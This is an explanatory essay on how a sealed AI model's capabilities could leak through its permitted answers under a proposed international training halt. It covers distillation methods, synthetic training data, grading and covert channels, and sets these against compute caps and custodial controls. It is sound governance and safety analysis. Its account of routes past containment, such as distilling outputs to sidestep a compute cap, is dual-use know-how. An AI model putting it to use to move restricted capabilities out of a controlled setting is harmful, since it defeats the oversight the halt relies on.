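# Capability leakage from a sealed AI model through its permitted outputs

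## What a sealed model is and what still leaves it

A sealed model is an AI model that a custodian keeps and runs in its own secure facility. Approved people can send it queries and receive answers, but they never get the model itself. Capability leakage occurs when another system or group gains the model's capabilities through those answers. The subject comes up in proposals for an international halt on training more powerful AI, because a halt may leave one very capable model that many people would like to use but nobody dares release. Containment means that no system outside the seal gains the model's restricted capabilities from it.

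A model is a file of numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on a huge quantity of text and tasks, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the weights to reduce that error slightly. Querying the model doesn't change its weights. The model takes the user's text and computes a probability for every token that could come next (a token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word). The software picks one token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

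Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, while a single cluster of only a few can run the finished model, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models, whose developers publish them, at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive.

### A halt that stops training but not use

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty, with commentary, showing what a halt could look like. The team, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to prevent AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" until somebody knows how to build it safely.

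The draft's main measure is a compute cap, a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs need no approval. Models that already exist when the treaty takes effect may undergo further training only up to 10^23 operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, four times the limit for a new model.

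Counting operations requires knowing where the chips are. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is too slow to be much use for a banned run. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, governs the arrangement by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body handles the technical work. Both governments also continue their own intelligence gathering, and the Council can order inspections of suspect sites. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

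Using existing models stays legal. The commentary gives ChatGPT as an example of a service that could keep running, and it treats continued use of AI chips as a reason for countries to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the design rests on an assumption. They write that checking that nobody is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. They accepted this difficulty because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to matter, and they insist that a halt should come before anyone has trained a model whose use would matter.

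That assumption looks weaker at the end of 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at two leading developers worry about models their employers have already built. The report drew on more than two dozen sources. If governments call a halt only once such a model exists, they start with the hard case, because the model that prompted the halt is already on someone's servers.

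### Deleting the model, or keeping it under seal

Barnett objects that deletion, the obvious response, cannot yet be verified. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves numerous intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might recover the weights from physical traces that the hardware gives off, and a developer who wanted to keep a secret copy would find this far easier than an outside thief would.

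The same doubt applies to a model that a custodian locks away and never runs, because securing one copy does not rule out copies elsewhere. Unlike deletion, locking the model away is reversible, but it leaves a copy that could be stolen.

The remaining option, locking the model away but allowing some uses, is very appealing because a model that can find dangerous flaws in software can also help people fix them. Anthropic already runs something similar in Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 further organisations, access to its model Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company later had to withdraw a successor, Mythos 5, and restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government approved. The parallel is only partial, because Anthropic is both the developer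 and the custodian, and no treaty inspector monitors it.

Barnett doubts that the option would work for a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments would have to detect prohibited work among the permitted queries or verify that chips run only approved, harmless models. They would have to do this even for small clusters, since a small cluster could run a stray copy. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult and that not training the model would cost far less, though a government that already has the model can no longer make that choice.

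### One query from request to answer

Four parties matter in the sealed arrangement. The custodian holds the weights and runs the queries. It might be the original developer, a government or an international body, but the draft treaty does not create this role. The approved user sends queries for an approved purpose. The inspector checks, on behalf of the other states, that the custodian is doing what it declared. The fourth party is anyone who later receives an output, such as a colleague, a customer, a reader of a published paper or someone with a training cluster. These recipients may never have agreed to any rules.

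Suppose an engineer at a water utility wants to know whether a control program has a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The engineer submits the code with a stated purpose. The request arrives at a single access point, the set-up recommended in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI. There the custodian checks the engineer's identity and remaining query allowance. An automated filter screens the request, and a person reviews doubtful cases. The model then runs on chips inside the facility, a second filter checks its output, and the custodian logs the exchange and releases the answer. A query is a permitted use if it meets the rules on user, purpose and content. The custodian can cut off access if the engineer turns out to have lied.

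*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that a promising way to oversee every use of a model is to stop its weights from leaving a data center and then monitor that data center closely. It also suggests restricting the data connection in and out of a group of chips, so that it can carry text but not the far heavier traffic of a training run spread over several sites.

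An inspector could eventually verify a good deal about such a facility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways for states to confirm that a declared model produced the declared outputs, and that models, data and code have the properties the rules require, though many of the necessary tools do not exist yet. The paper also cautions that a separate analysis is needed to determine whether a technical rule achieves its policy aim, which matters a great deal for sealed models.

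The utility's engineer now has a report that explains the flaw and proposes a repair. The engineer forwards it to the company that sells the program, and the company publishes the repair with an explanation. Nobody has misbehaved, but people the custodian never vetted now have the model's text. Such sharing is often intended. Anthropic, for example, promised to share what it learns from Glasswing "so the whole industry can benefit".

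### What an output can contain

The engineer received an answer, the report, but the same query could also have returned other things. Many current models write a reasoning trace, step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. In this case, the trace would include the suspected flaws the model ruled out and how it ruled them out. Developers often hide the trace or show only a summary. An interface can also return token probabilities, the model's probability for each token that could have come next, which show how likely the alternatives to each token in the answer were.

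If the engineer had submitted ten candidate repairs and asked which was best, the output might have been only ten scores. If the engineer had asked for the repair itself, the output would have been code, which works for anyone who runs it, whether or not they understand it. If the custodian lets the model work as an agent, operating software by itself, the model opens a test copy of the control system, tries an attack, installs the repair and tries the attack again. The output is then this series of actions, and a record of them also demonstrates how to do the job.

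The custodian can withhold traces and probabilities and still offer a useful service, but it has to provide the answer, or whatever else the user came for.

### Stolen weights and leaked capability

Capability leakage is easy to confuse with the theft of weights, which governments and companies already worry about. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the security of weights and controlled access for a limited set of users as separate measures, a distinction worth keeping. A thief who copies the weights has the entire model and can run it, retrain it or pass it on. With capability leakage, the weights stay where they are, and another system or group has to learn from the model's text or act on it, usually gaining only part of the model's capability.

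Rough arithmetic shows why protecting a model's weights does little to protect its capabilities. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 750 words, or some five kilobytes, so a terabyte of weights is as much data as 200 million such answers. Smuggling the weights out over a narrow data connection would therefore be very slow. But somebody who trains another model on the answers only wants similar performance on some range of tasks, and the number of answers that takes can't be worked out from the size of the weights. Another measure on the same list, building models that run only on particular hardware, would hinder someone who stole the weights but wouldn't affect text that a user already has.

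*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) anticipated part of this problem. Structured access is meant to let people use a model as a tool without giving them the information they would need to recreate it. The paper distinguishes controls on use from controls on modification and reproduction. It names training a new model on the old one's outputs as a threat that the second kind of control should address, and suggests query quotas to limit it.

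Shevlane argues against the alternative to structured access, publishing selected information about a model, because nobody can recall information once it is out, recipients can easily pass it on, and no level of "how to" knowledge is enough to do good but not enough to do harm. These points seem right, but they also apply to many of a sealed model's answers, which are information too, and often "how to" knowledge. Structured access keeps the model under control but not the outputs it has already given to users.

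### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer security has an older form of the question. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else. The customer needs to be sure that the service won't pass the data to the service's owner. Lampson remarked that a wrong result leaves the customer with evidence but a leak generally doesn't, which makes leaks nastier in that respect.

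Lampson sorted the possible leaks by the channel they use. Storage channels are files or other memory that the service can write and the owner can read later. Legitimate channels, such as the bill the owner has to see, exist for a proper purpose but can carry a hidden message. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, one program can vary its load on the machine in a pattern, and another program can read the pattern from the changes in speed.

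Total isolation, which forbids the confined program to call any other program, would close all of these, but Lampson thought it quite impractical. The note proposes weaker rules instead. If a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, that program must be confined too. The customer, not the service, must determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels, and the operating system must enforce this. Where enforcement takes too many resources, the customer can accept a limit on how much information a channel carries. For instance, a suitably restricted bill can convey only a few bits or tens of bits.

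Much of this applies to a sealed model, whose response times and bills could also carry a hidden message. But in Lampson's problem the secret belongs to the caller, so output to the caller is always fine, and the aim is to keep the program from transmitting information to anyone else. With a sealed model, the secret is what the service can do, and the caller is the person who might take it. Lampson mentioned that a service may need protection from its customers, but set the matter aside.

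A custodian could close every storage, billing and timing channel and still leave the widest one open, because capability leaks through the useful answers themselves. Cutting that channel down to a few bits would end most of the uses that justified keeping the model. Lampson's rule about calling other programs also becomes very demanding when applied to answers, because everyone who receives one would have to be confined as well, and a published medical result is available to everyone.

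### Three ways out

A sealed model's capabilities can leak through its outputs in three ways. Someone can train a new model directly on its answers, which is called distillation. Someone can use the sealed model to write training material for another model or to grade that model's attempts during training. Or someone can apply a research result the sealed model produced, such as a cheaper training method, which doesn't require training any model on its outputs.

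Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that AI progress depends mainly on compute, algorithms and data, and that a durable halt has to address all three because advances in one would otherwise offset limits on another. A compute cap limits only compute, and a sealed model in daily use can supply algorithms and data.

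## Training a new model on the sealed model's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it on their own models, to get a small model that is cheaper to run and performs almost as well as a large one, but anyone with enough of a sealed model's outputs can use it too.

Training a new model (the student) on the answers of a sealed model (the teacher) takes four steps. First, someone chooses the prompts, which largely determine what the student can learn. If the student is meant to find software flaws, the prompts might be programs that contain them. Second, they give the teacher the prompts and collect its answers, often discarding those that are wrong or garbled. Third, they train the student, usually an existing model with published weights, to bring its output closer to the teacher's. Finally, they test the student on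 problems that were not among the prompts, since it may reproduce answers from its training without being able to solve other problems.

The custodian can observe only the prompts an attacker chooses and the answers the attacker collects. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, count prompts and queries as an attacker's only costs and treat everything else as free, because it happens on the attacker's own machines. They point out that good prompts are expensive to produce in bulk.

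Sometimes the person training the student doesn't need to query the teacher. To build a broad imitation of ChatGPT, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, gathered conversations that ChatGPT's users had already posted online. With a sealed model, the equivalent would be answers that approved users have published or passed on.

### Matching token probabilities

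The original form of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed it for images and speech, but it works the same way for tokens. A model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

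$$\text{probability of token } i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so that unlikely tokens get more probability. Training compares the teacher's probabilities $q_i$ with the student's probabilities $p_i$, both at the same temperature, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss:

$$L = -T^2 \sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

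The loss is lowest when the two distributions match. The factor $T^2$ offsets the smaller adjustments that a higher temperature produces.

Suppose the text so far is "The fever suggests an" and only three tokens can follow. The teacher's logits for them are 4, 2 and 0. Two students both give the token with the highest logit a probability of 0.6 but split the remaining 0.4 differently between the other two.

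| Next token | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student A, T = 1 | Student B, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infection | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| inflammation | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| umbrella | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If the trainer has only the word "infection", both students have the same loss, −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51, even though student B gives "umbrella" three times the probability of "inflammation". With the teacher's probabilities at temperature 1, student A's loss is 0.62 and student B's is 0.73, so training can now correct B's mistake. At temperature 2 the losses are 3.66 and 4.00. The difference triples because the higher temperature gives more weight to the teacher's ranking of the wrong answers.

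Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors on the test images after ordinary training. When they also trained it to match a larger network's probabilities at temperature 20, it made 74, close to the larger network's 67. In another run, they removed every image of a 3 from the small network's training material. After they corrected one number in the network that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had apparently learned to recognise them from the larger network's probabilities for images of other digits, which indicated how much each image resembled a 3.

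This form needs an interface that returns token probabilities, preferably for the whole vocabulary. Many providers used to return these probabilities but have restricted them because of the risk of extraction, according to Libon and colleagues.

### Training on whole answers

A student can also learn from the teacher's text alone. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked this out for machine translation. Ideally, they wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for complete answers:

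$$L = -\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a complete answer, $q$ is the probability the teacher gives that answer and $p$ is the student's. The sum covers every possible answer, and there are far too many to compute. Kim and Rush therefore kept just one, an answer $\hat{y}$ to which the teacher gives a high probability:

$$L \approx -\log p(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

This is the usual loss for training a model on text, except that another model wrote the text. People now call it supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, and it is the standard way to distil one language model into another. Kim and Rush's much smaller English-to-German student roughly matched its teacher's quality and ran ten times faster, although the method looks like a crude approximation. In German-to-English translation, the single answer they kept accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's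 total probability on average.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why so little is lost without the token probabilities. If the answers are random samples from the teacher, on average they push the student's weights in exactly the same direction as the full probabilities would at temperature 1, though any one answer is a noisier signal. In the fever example, a teacher that completed the sentence 1,000 times would write "inflammation" about 117 times and "umbrella" about 16 times, so its text would eventually reveal the same ranking. Withholding token probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient, but can't prevent it while the interface still returns ordinary answers.

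Answers that include a reasoning trace are especially good training material because the new model can learn how to break a problem down as well as what to answer.

### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student that trains only on the teacher's text has a weakness. When it later works alone and makes an early mistake, it has to continue from a position that the teacher's text rarely covered, and more mistakes tend to follow. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers. The teacher then processes each attempt and computes its own probabilities at every token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. A common choice of loss is the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's:

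$$L = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The sum now weights each answer by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. The student's loss is therefore high when it writes answers that the teacher would be very unlikely to write.

On-policy distillation requires more from the interface than the other two forms do, because the interface must accept text that the teacher didn't write and return the teacher's probabilities for it. Probabilities for a few tokens at each position may be enough, since the experiments in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used only the teacher's 32 most probable tokens. Scoring is quick because the teacher processes a finished text instead of generating one, and most of the training time goes into generating the student's text.

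Developers often combine these methods. In *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), the student first trained on solutions written by the teacher and then on its own scored attempts. Alibaba's Qwen team describes the same order in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A sealed model that returned only text could be used for the first stage, but not for the second in this form.

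### How much capability reaches the student

The Chinese company DeepSeek made one of the clearest comparisons. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company generated 800,000 samples with its reasoning model, R1, and used them to fine-tune smaller models that other companies had published. DeepSeek also trained a separate copy of one of the base models, Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion weights), by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for both versions of Qwen2.5-32B and for R1.

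| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Distillation closed 78% of the gap to R1 on AIME but only 43% on the science questions. Both versions started from the same base model, so the difference between them doesn't come from the base model. DeepSeek's samples included R1's full reasoning traces, an advantage that a sealed model's users might not have. But its researchers skipped reinforcement learning after distillation, even though they expected it to improve the distilled models substantially.

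On-policy distillation outperformed reinforcement learning in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team started with a model of 8 billion weights that had already trained on larger models' answers and scored 55.0 on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 in 1,800.

These GPU-hours matter for a compute cap. If the Qwen team's GPUs were H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves undeclared would have needed about 47 days for the reinforcement learning and less than five for the distillation. The 1,800 GPU-hours for distillation don't include training the teacher, but people who distil a sealed model don't have to train the teacher either.

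Developers also distil models that they haven't released. When Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced that it had distilled Maverick from Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training. People who downloaded Maverick got a model that Behemoth had helped to train, but Meta kept Behemoth's weights. Meta had unrestricted access to Behemoth's output probabilities, so the case is better evidence of how normal the practice is than of what an outsider could achieve through a narrow interface.

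### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can work better than distillation, although DeepSeek's and Qwen's results might suggest otherwise. Javaheri and colleagues trained eight small base models with each method on the same mathematics questions, and reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in seven of them. The exception was a model that habitually wrote code and then invented its output, a habit that reinforcement learning strengthened and distillation removed.

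Javaheri and colleagues had enough computing power to try both methods in succession on the five smallest models. The combination had the best average score for all five. The scores below are average percentages over three mathematics tests.

| Student | Base model | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
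| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

The combination scored at most 1.3 points higher than reinforcement learning alone for the Qwen models, a difference too small to mean much, and more than six points higher for Llama and Gemma.

The difference in teachers probably explains much of why reinforcement learning won here but lost in DeepSeek's comparison. DeepSeek's students learned from a far more capable model. Most of the students in the later experiment learned from a model of 14 billion weights that had itself been trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning, so they had less to learn from it. The Qwen team's comparison began with a student that had already been through one round of distillation, so its reinforcement learning run combined both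 methods.

Javaheri and colleagues explain the benefit of the combination with a measure called pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-s)^k$$

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the successful attempts, so it does little for problems the model never solves. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and gets eight attempts per round, the chance of at least one success to reinforce in a round is 0.8%. If distillation raises the success rate to only one in 20, that chance rises to 34%.

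The loss used in distillation heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher is likely to write. This spreads the student's probability over many approaches, including some wrong ones, and reinforcement learning then concentrates it on the approaches that work. The measurements fit this explanation, since reinforcement learning improved the students' accuracy on a single attempt more than distillation did, while distillation gave the larger improvement in their success within many attempts.

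Similarly, the Qwen team found that on-policy distillation raised their student model's pass@64 on AIME 2024 from 90.0 to 93.3, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. However, AIME has only 30 problems a year, so this improvement amounts to one more problem solved.

All of this evidence on the combination comes from mathematics and from students with at most 3 billion weights. If it holds more widely, a student's score straight after distillation understates how much the teacher's outputs helped the person training the student. Javaheri and colleagues also found that this understatement can make defences against distillation look more effective than they are.

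### When a teacher saves compute

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how a student's performance depends on its size, its training data and its teacher. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, using up to 512 billion tokens. Their measure of performance was the loss on ordinary web text, where a lower loss means better prediction of the next token. The formula they fitted is

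$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

$L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ is the teacher's. $N_S$ is the number of weights in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on during distillation. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other symbols are constants that Busbridge and colleagues estimated from experiments.

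The formula sets the student's loss equal to the teacher's loss plus a shortfall. The last bracket makes the shortfall smaller for larger students and for students that train on more tokens. The factors before it make the shortfall larger as the teacher gets better, because a better teacher is harder to match. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's loss. The formula predicted the students' losses to within about 1%. A few students ended up with a lower loss than their teacher, so the teacher's loss isn't a strict limit.

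Whether distillation saves compute depends on who pays for the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues approximate the total number of operations as

$$C \approx 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)\,(\delta_1 D_S + 3\,\delta_2 D_T)$$

where $F(N)$ is the number of operations a model with $N$ weights needs to process one token, and $N_T$ and $D_T$ are the teacher's size and training tokens. The first term is the cost of training the student. Setting $\delta_1$ to 1 adds the cost of running the teacher, and setting $\delta_2$ to 1 adds the cost of training it. Someone who has to train a teacher just to produce one student would do better to train the student directly. If the teacher already exists, distillation is more efficient up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up.

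Someone distilling a sealed model spends effectively none of their own compute on training or running the teacher. Another organisation trained it, and the custodian's chips run it, though the user may pay a fee. A compute cap that counts only the student's own training operations would miss the teacher's contribution entirely. The cap also keeps people at modest amounts of compute, where a teacher helps most.

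Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. If the 800,000 samples averaged 5,000 tokens each, which is only a guess, training DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student on them once would take about 8 × 10^20 operations. The draft treaty's limit on further training of an existing model is more than 100 times higher.

The scaling law doesn't apply directly here. Busbridge and colleagues distilled models from scratch using the teacher's token probabilities throughout, and few interfaces would supply those for billions of tokens. A low loss on web text also doesn't guarantee that a student can do difficult work. Neither point changes the accounting of who pays for the teacher.

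### What limits the student

Smaller student models learn less from a teacher's answers. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the score on AIME, a mathematics exam, was 28.9 with 1.5 billion weights, 55.5 with 7 billion, 69.7 with 14 billion and 72.6 with 32 billion. The smallest model beat GPT-4o, a leading general model of 2024, on AIME by 28.9 to 9.3, but lost to it on graduate-level science by 33.8 to 49.9 and on programming by 16.9 to 32.9.

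Busbridge and colleagues repeatedly observed a capacity gap, in which improving the teacher eventually made the student worse. The teacher's predictions became harder for the student to match, until the student could no longer benefit from the improvements. They attribute this to a difference between the teacher's and student's ability to learn, which depends only partly on size.

The capacity gap gives a custodian some protection, since a sealed model may be far more capable than any student model available outside. But this protection is weak if outsiders can get large open models, and the R1 results show that a student can gain a lot while still falling short of its teacher.

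In 2023 there were stronger grounds for thinking that training on a model's answers transfers little of its capability. Several groups had trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that these models nearly matched it. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitation's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, reasoning and programming, the models trained to imitate ChatGPT broadly were no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy, and the raters often missed the errors. Starting from a stronger base model improved the imitations much more than adding imitation data, which barely helped.

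Later results overturn part of this. DeepSeek's and Qwen's student models improved on questions with checkable answers, where a confident style does not raise the score. By then, the base models were much stronger, and the training material was mostly worked solutions to hard problems instead of everyday conversations. Gudibande and colleagues had expected imitation to be useful for a sufficiently strong base model, so the later results contradict their paper's title more than its explanation.

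Gudibande and colleagues also reported one success, which matters more for a sealed model than their broad failures. Starting with ten example questions about facts in Wikipedia, they had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar questions with answers. A model trained on this set improved greatly on that kind of question and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. Someone who wants to copy a single restricted skill, such as finding flaws in industrial software, is attempting this narrower and easier kind of imitation. They can also now start from a much better base model than any used in that study.

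## Using the sealed model to write and grade training material

Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT to expand ten example questions into 6,000 and to write the answers. The questions are useful even without the answers if something can check the student's own attempts. A sealed model can therefore help train another model that never imitates it. Synthetic data is training material written by a model, and a grader is a model that scores another model's answers during training.

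| Use | What the user submits | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Writing problems | A topic or a few examples | New problems, often with short reference answers |
| Rewriting or filtering text | Existing documents | Cleaner versions, or a label to keep or discard each one |
| Building tasks with automatic checks | A description of a setting | Practice software, tasks, and code that checks the results |
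| Grading | A problem and the student's attempts | A score for each attempt, or a ranking |

### Writing problems

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made 50,275 exercises for a model that answers questions by searching the web. A program picked obscure subjects from web pages, and an agent researched each one and wrote a question with a short answer. Several agents running DeepSeek's models in different configurations then tried to answer each question. A checking agent kept the question only if the recorded answer was correct and every attempt was wrong.

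Without a filter like this, the problems tend to be too easy. *AutoGym* (2026) notes that models of similar ability can often solve tasks that a model wrote in a single pass, however convoluted the wording. This matters less when a strong sealed model writes problems for a weak student, since a problem that is easy for the sealed model may still be hard for the student. Hiding reasoning traces wouldn't help the custodian much, because an exercise needs only a question and a final answer.

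### Rewriting and filtering text

Models learn most of their general knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase of training on ordinary text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested whether synthetic text speeds this up. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. The synthetic text came from a small open model, which rewrote web pages as clear, encyclopedia-like prose or as questions and answers, and also wrote new textbook chapters.

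With plenty of data, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster, and training on textbook chapters alone was clearly worse.

A speed-up of that size would help anyone working under a compute cap, but they wouldn't need a sealed model to get it. Kang and colleagues found that generators with more than about 8 billion weights didn't necessarily produce better data, and anyone can download a model of that size. They measured loss on general English text, excluding code and mathematics, so a stronger model might still help with specialised technical material.

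The sealed model outputs even less text when it filters training material. Its label to keep or discard a document is a single bit, and none of its prose enters the training set. For its programming exercises, DeepSeek started with millions of problem reports and matching repairs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used simple rules and a model's judgements to discard the poor ones.

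### Building tasks with automatic checks

An agent learns by acting, so its training exercises must include software for it to act on and a verifier, a program that tests whether it succeeded. In *ReSyn* (2026), the verifier scores each of the student's attempts 1 or 0, and reinforcement learning uses these scores to train the student.

DeepSeek had an agent build 1,827 of these practice environments, with 4,417 tasks. One task is to plan a three-day trip without repeating a hotel or restaurant, under spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a plan that fits is hard, but a short program can check whether a given plan does. The agent began with an easy version of the task, wrote a solution and a verifier, and confirmed that the solution passed. It then made the task harder step by step, updating the solution and verifier each time.

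DeepSeek tested the model that wrote the tasks on a sample of 50, and it solved only 12% at the first attempt. The best outside model solved 62%. A model can evidently write exercises much harder than those it can usually solve, because it is easier to build a problem and its solution together than to solve the finished problem. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone substantially improved a DeepSeek model on three outside tests of tool use, while training only on search and programming tasks did not.

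*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the sealed case, because the student models came from a different company than the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 wrote 1,000 environments, such as online shops and travel services, and 10,000 tasks. This cost about $57 per 100 samples, which would put the whole set at under $600. Each environment had a database, about 35 tools for working with it, and code that compared the database before and after an attempt. GPT-5 also judged the attempts, at about $1.80 per training step.

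The students were Qwen3 models, which trained for at most 96 steps on their own attempts at about a third of the tasks. The model with 8 billion weights improved from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, a test of using software tools. Most of the gain came on simple tasks. On the tasks that needed the most tool calls, it improved only from 43.9 to 45.0.

Model-written environments are often faulty. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks in one raw set could be completed, though three rounds of automatic repair raised this to 90.7%. An open Qwen model could also run Wang and colleagues' pipeline, though with more bugs. A sealed model would add most where open models lack the knowledge to build a realistic exercise, such as an industrial control system with a subtle flaw.

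### Grading attempts against a rubric

Many questions have no answer that a program can check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write a rubric for each question, a list of criteria with weights. A grader then decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

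One of their questions asks how much bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends a cautious 150. The rubric has seven criteria, whose weights add up to 5.3. An answer that applies the formula correctly, shows the steps and uses the patient's data, but recommends all 780 units, earns 2.4 points, or a reward of 0.45. The same answer would earn 5.0 points, or 0.94, if it recommended 150 units, explained why and warned of the risks of overcorrection. The student receives only the reward, not the reference answer.

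Gunjal and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others, using criteria written by doctors.

| Training method | Score on the medical test (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Grader gives a mark from 1 to 10, without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Grader uses a model-written rubric, made without reference answers | 32.0 |
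| Grader uses a model-written rubric, made with reference answers | 35.9 |
| Grader uses a rubric written by people | 34.8 |

In the rubric runs in this table, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up the weights. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, did the grading in both training and the main tests, so part of the gain may come from the student learning to write answers that this particular grader scores highly. Even so, training with grades improved this student far more than training it to copy expert answers.

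Grading also costs little, about $12 for 50 training steps in *Autorubric* (2026), but the student's average score there rose for three passes through the data and then fell. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of having already used Claude as a rubric-based grader.

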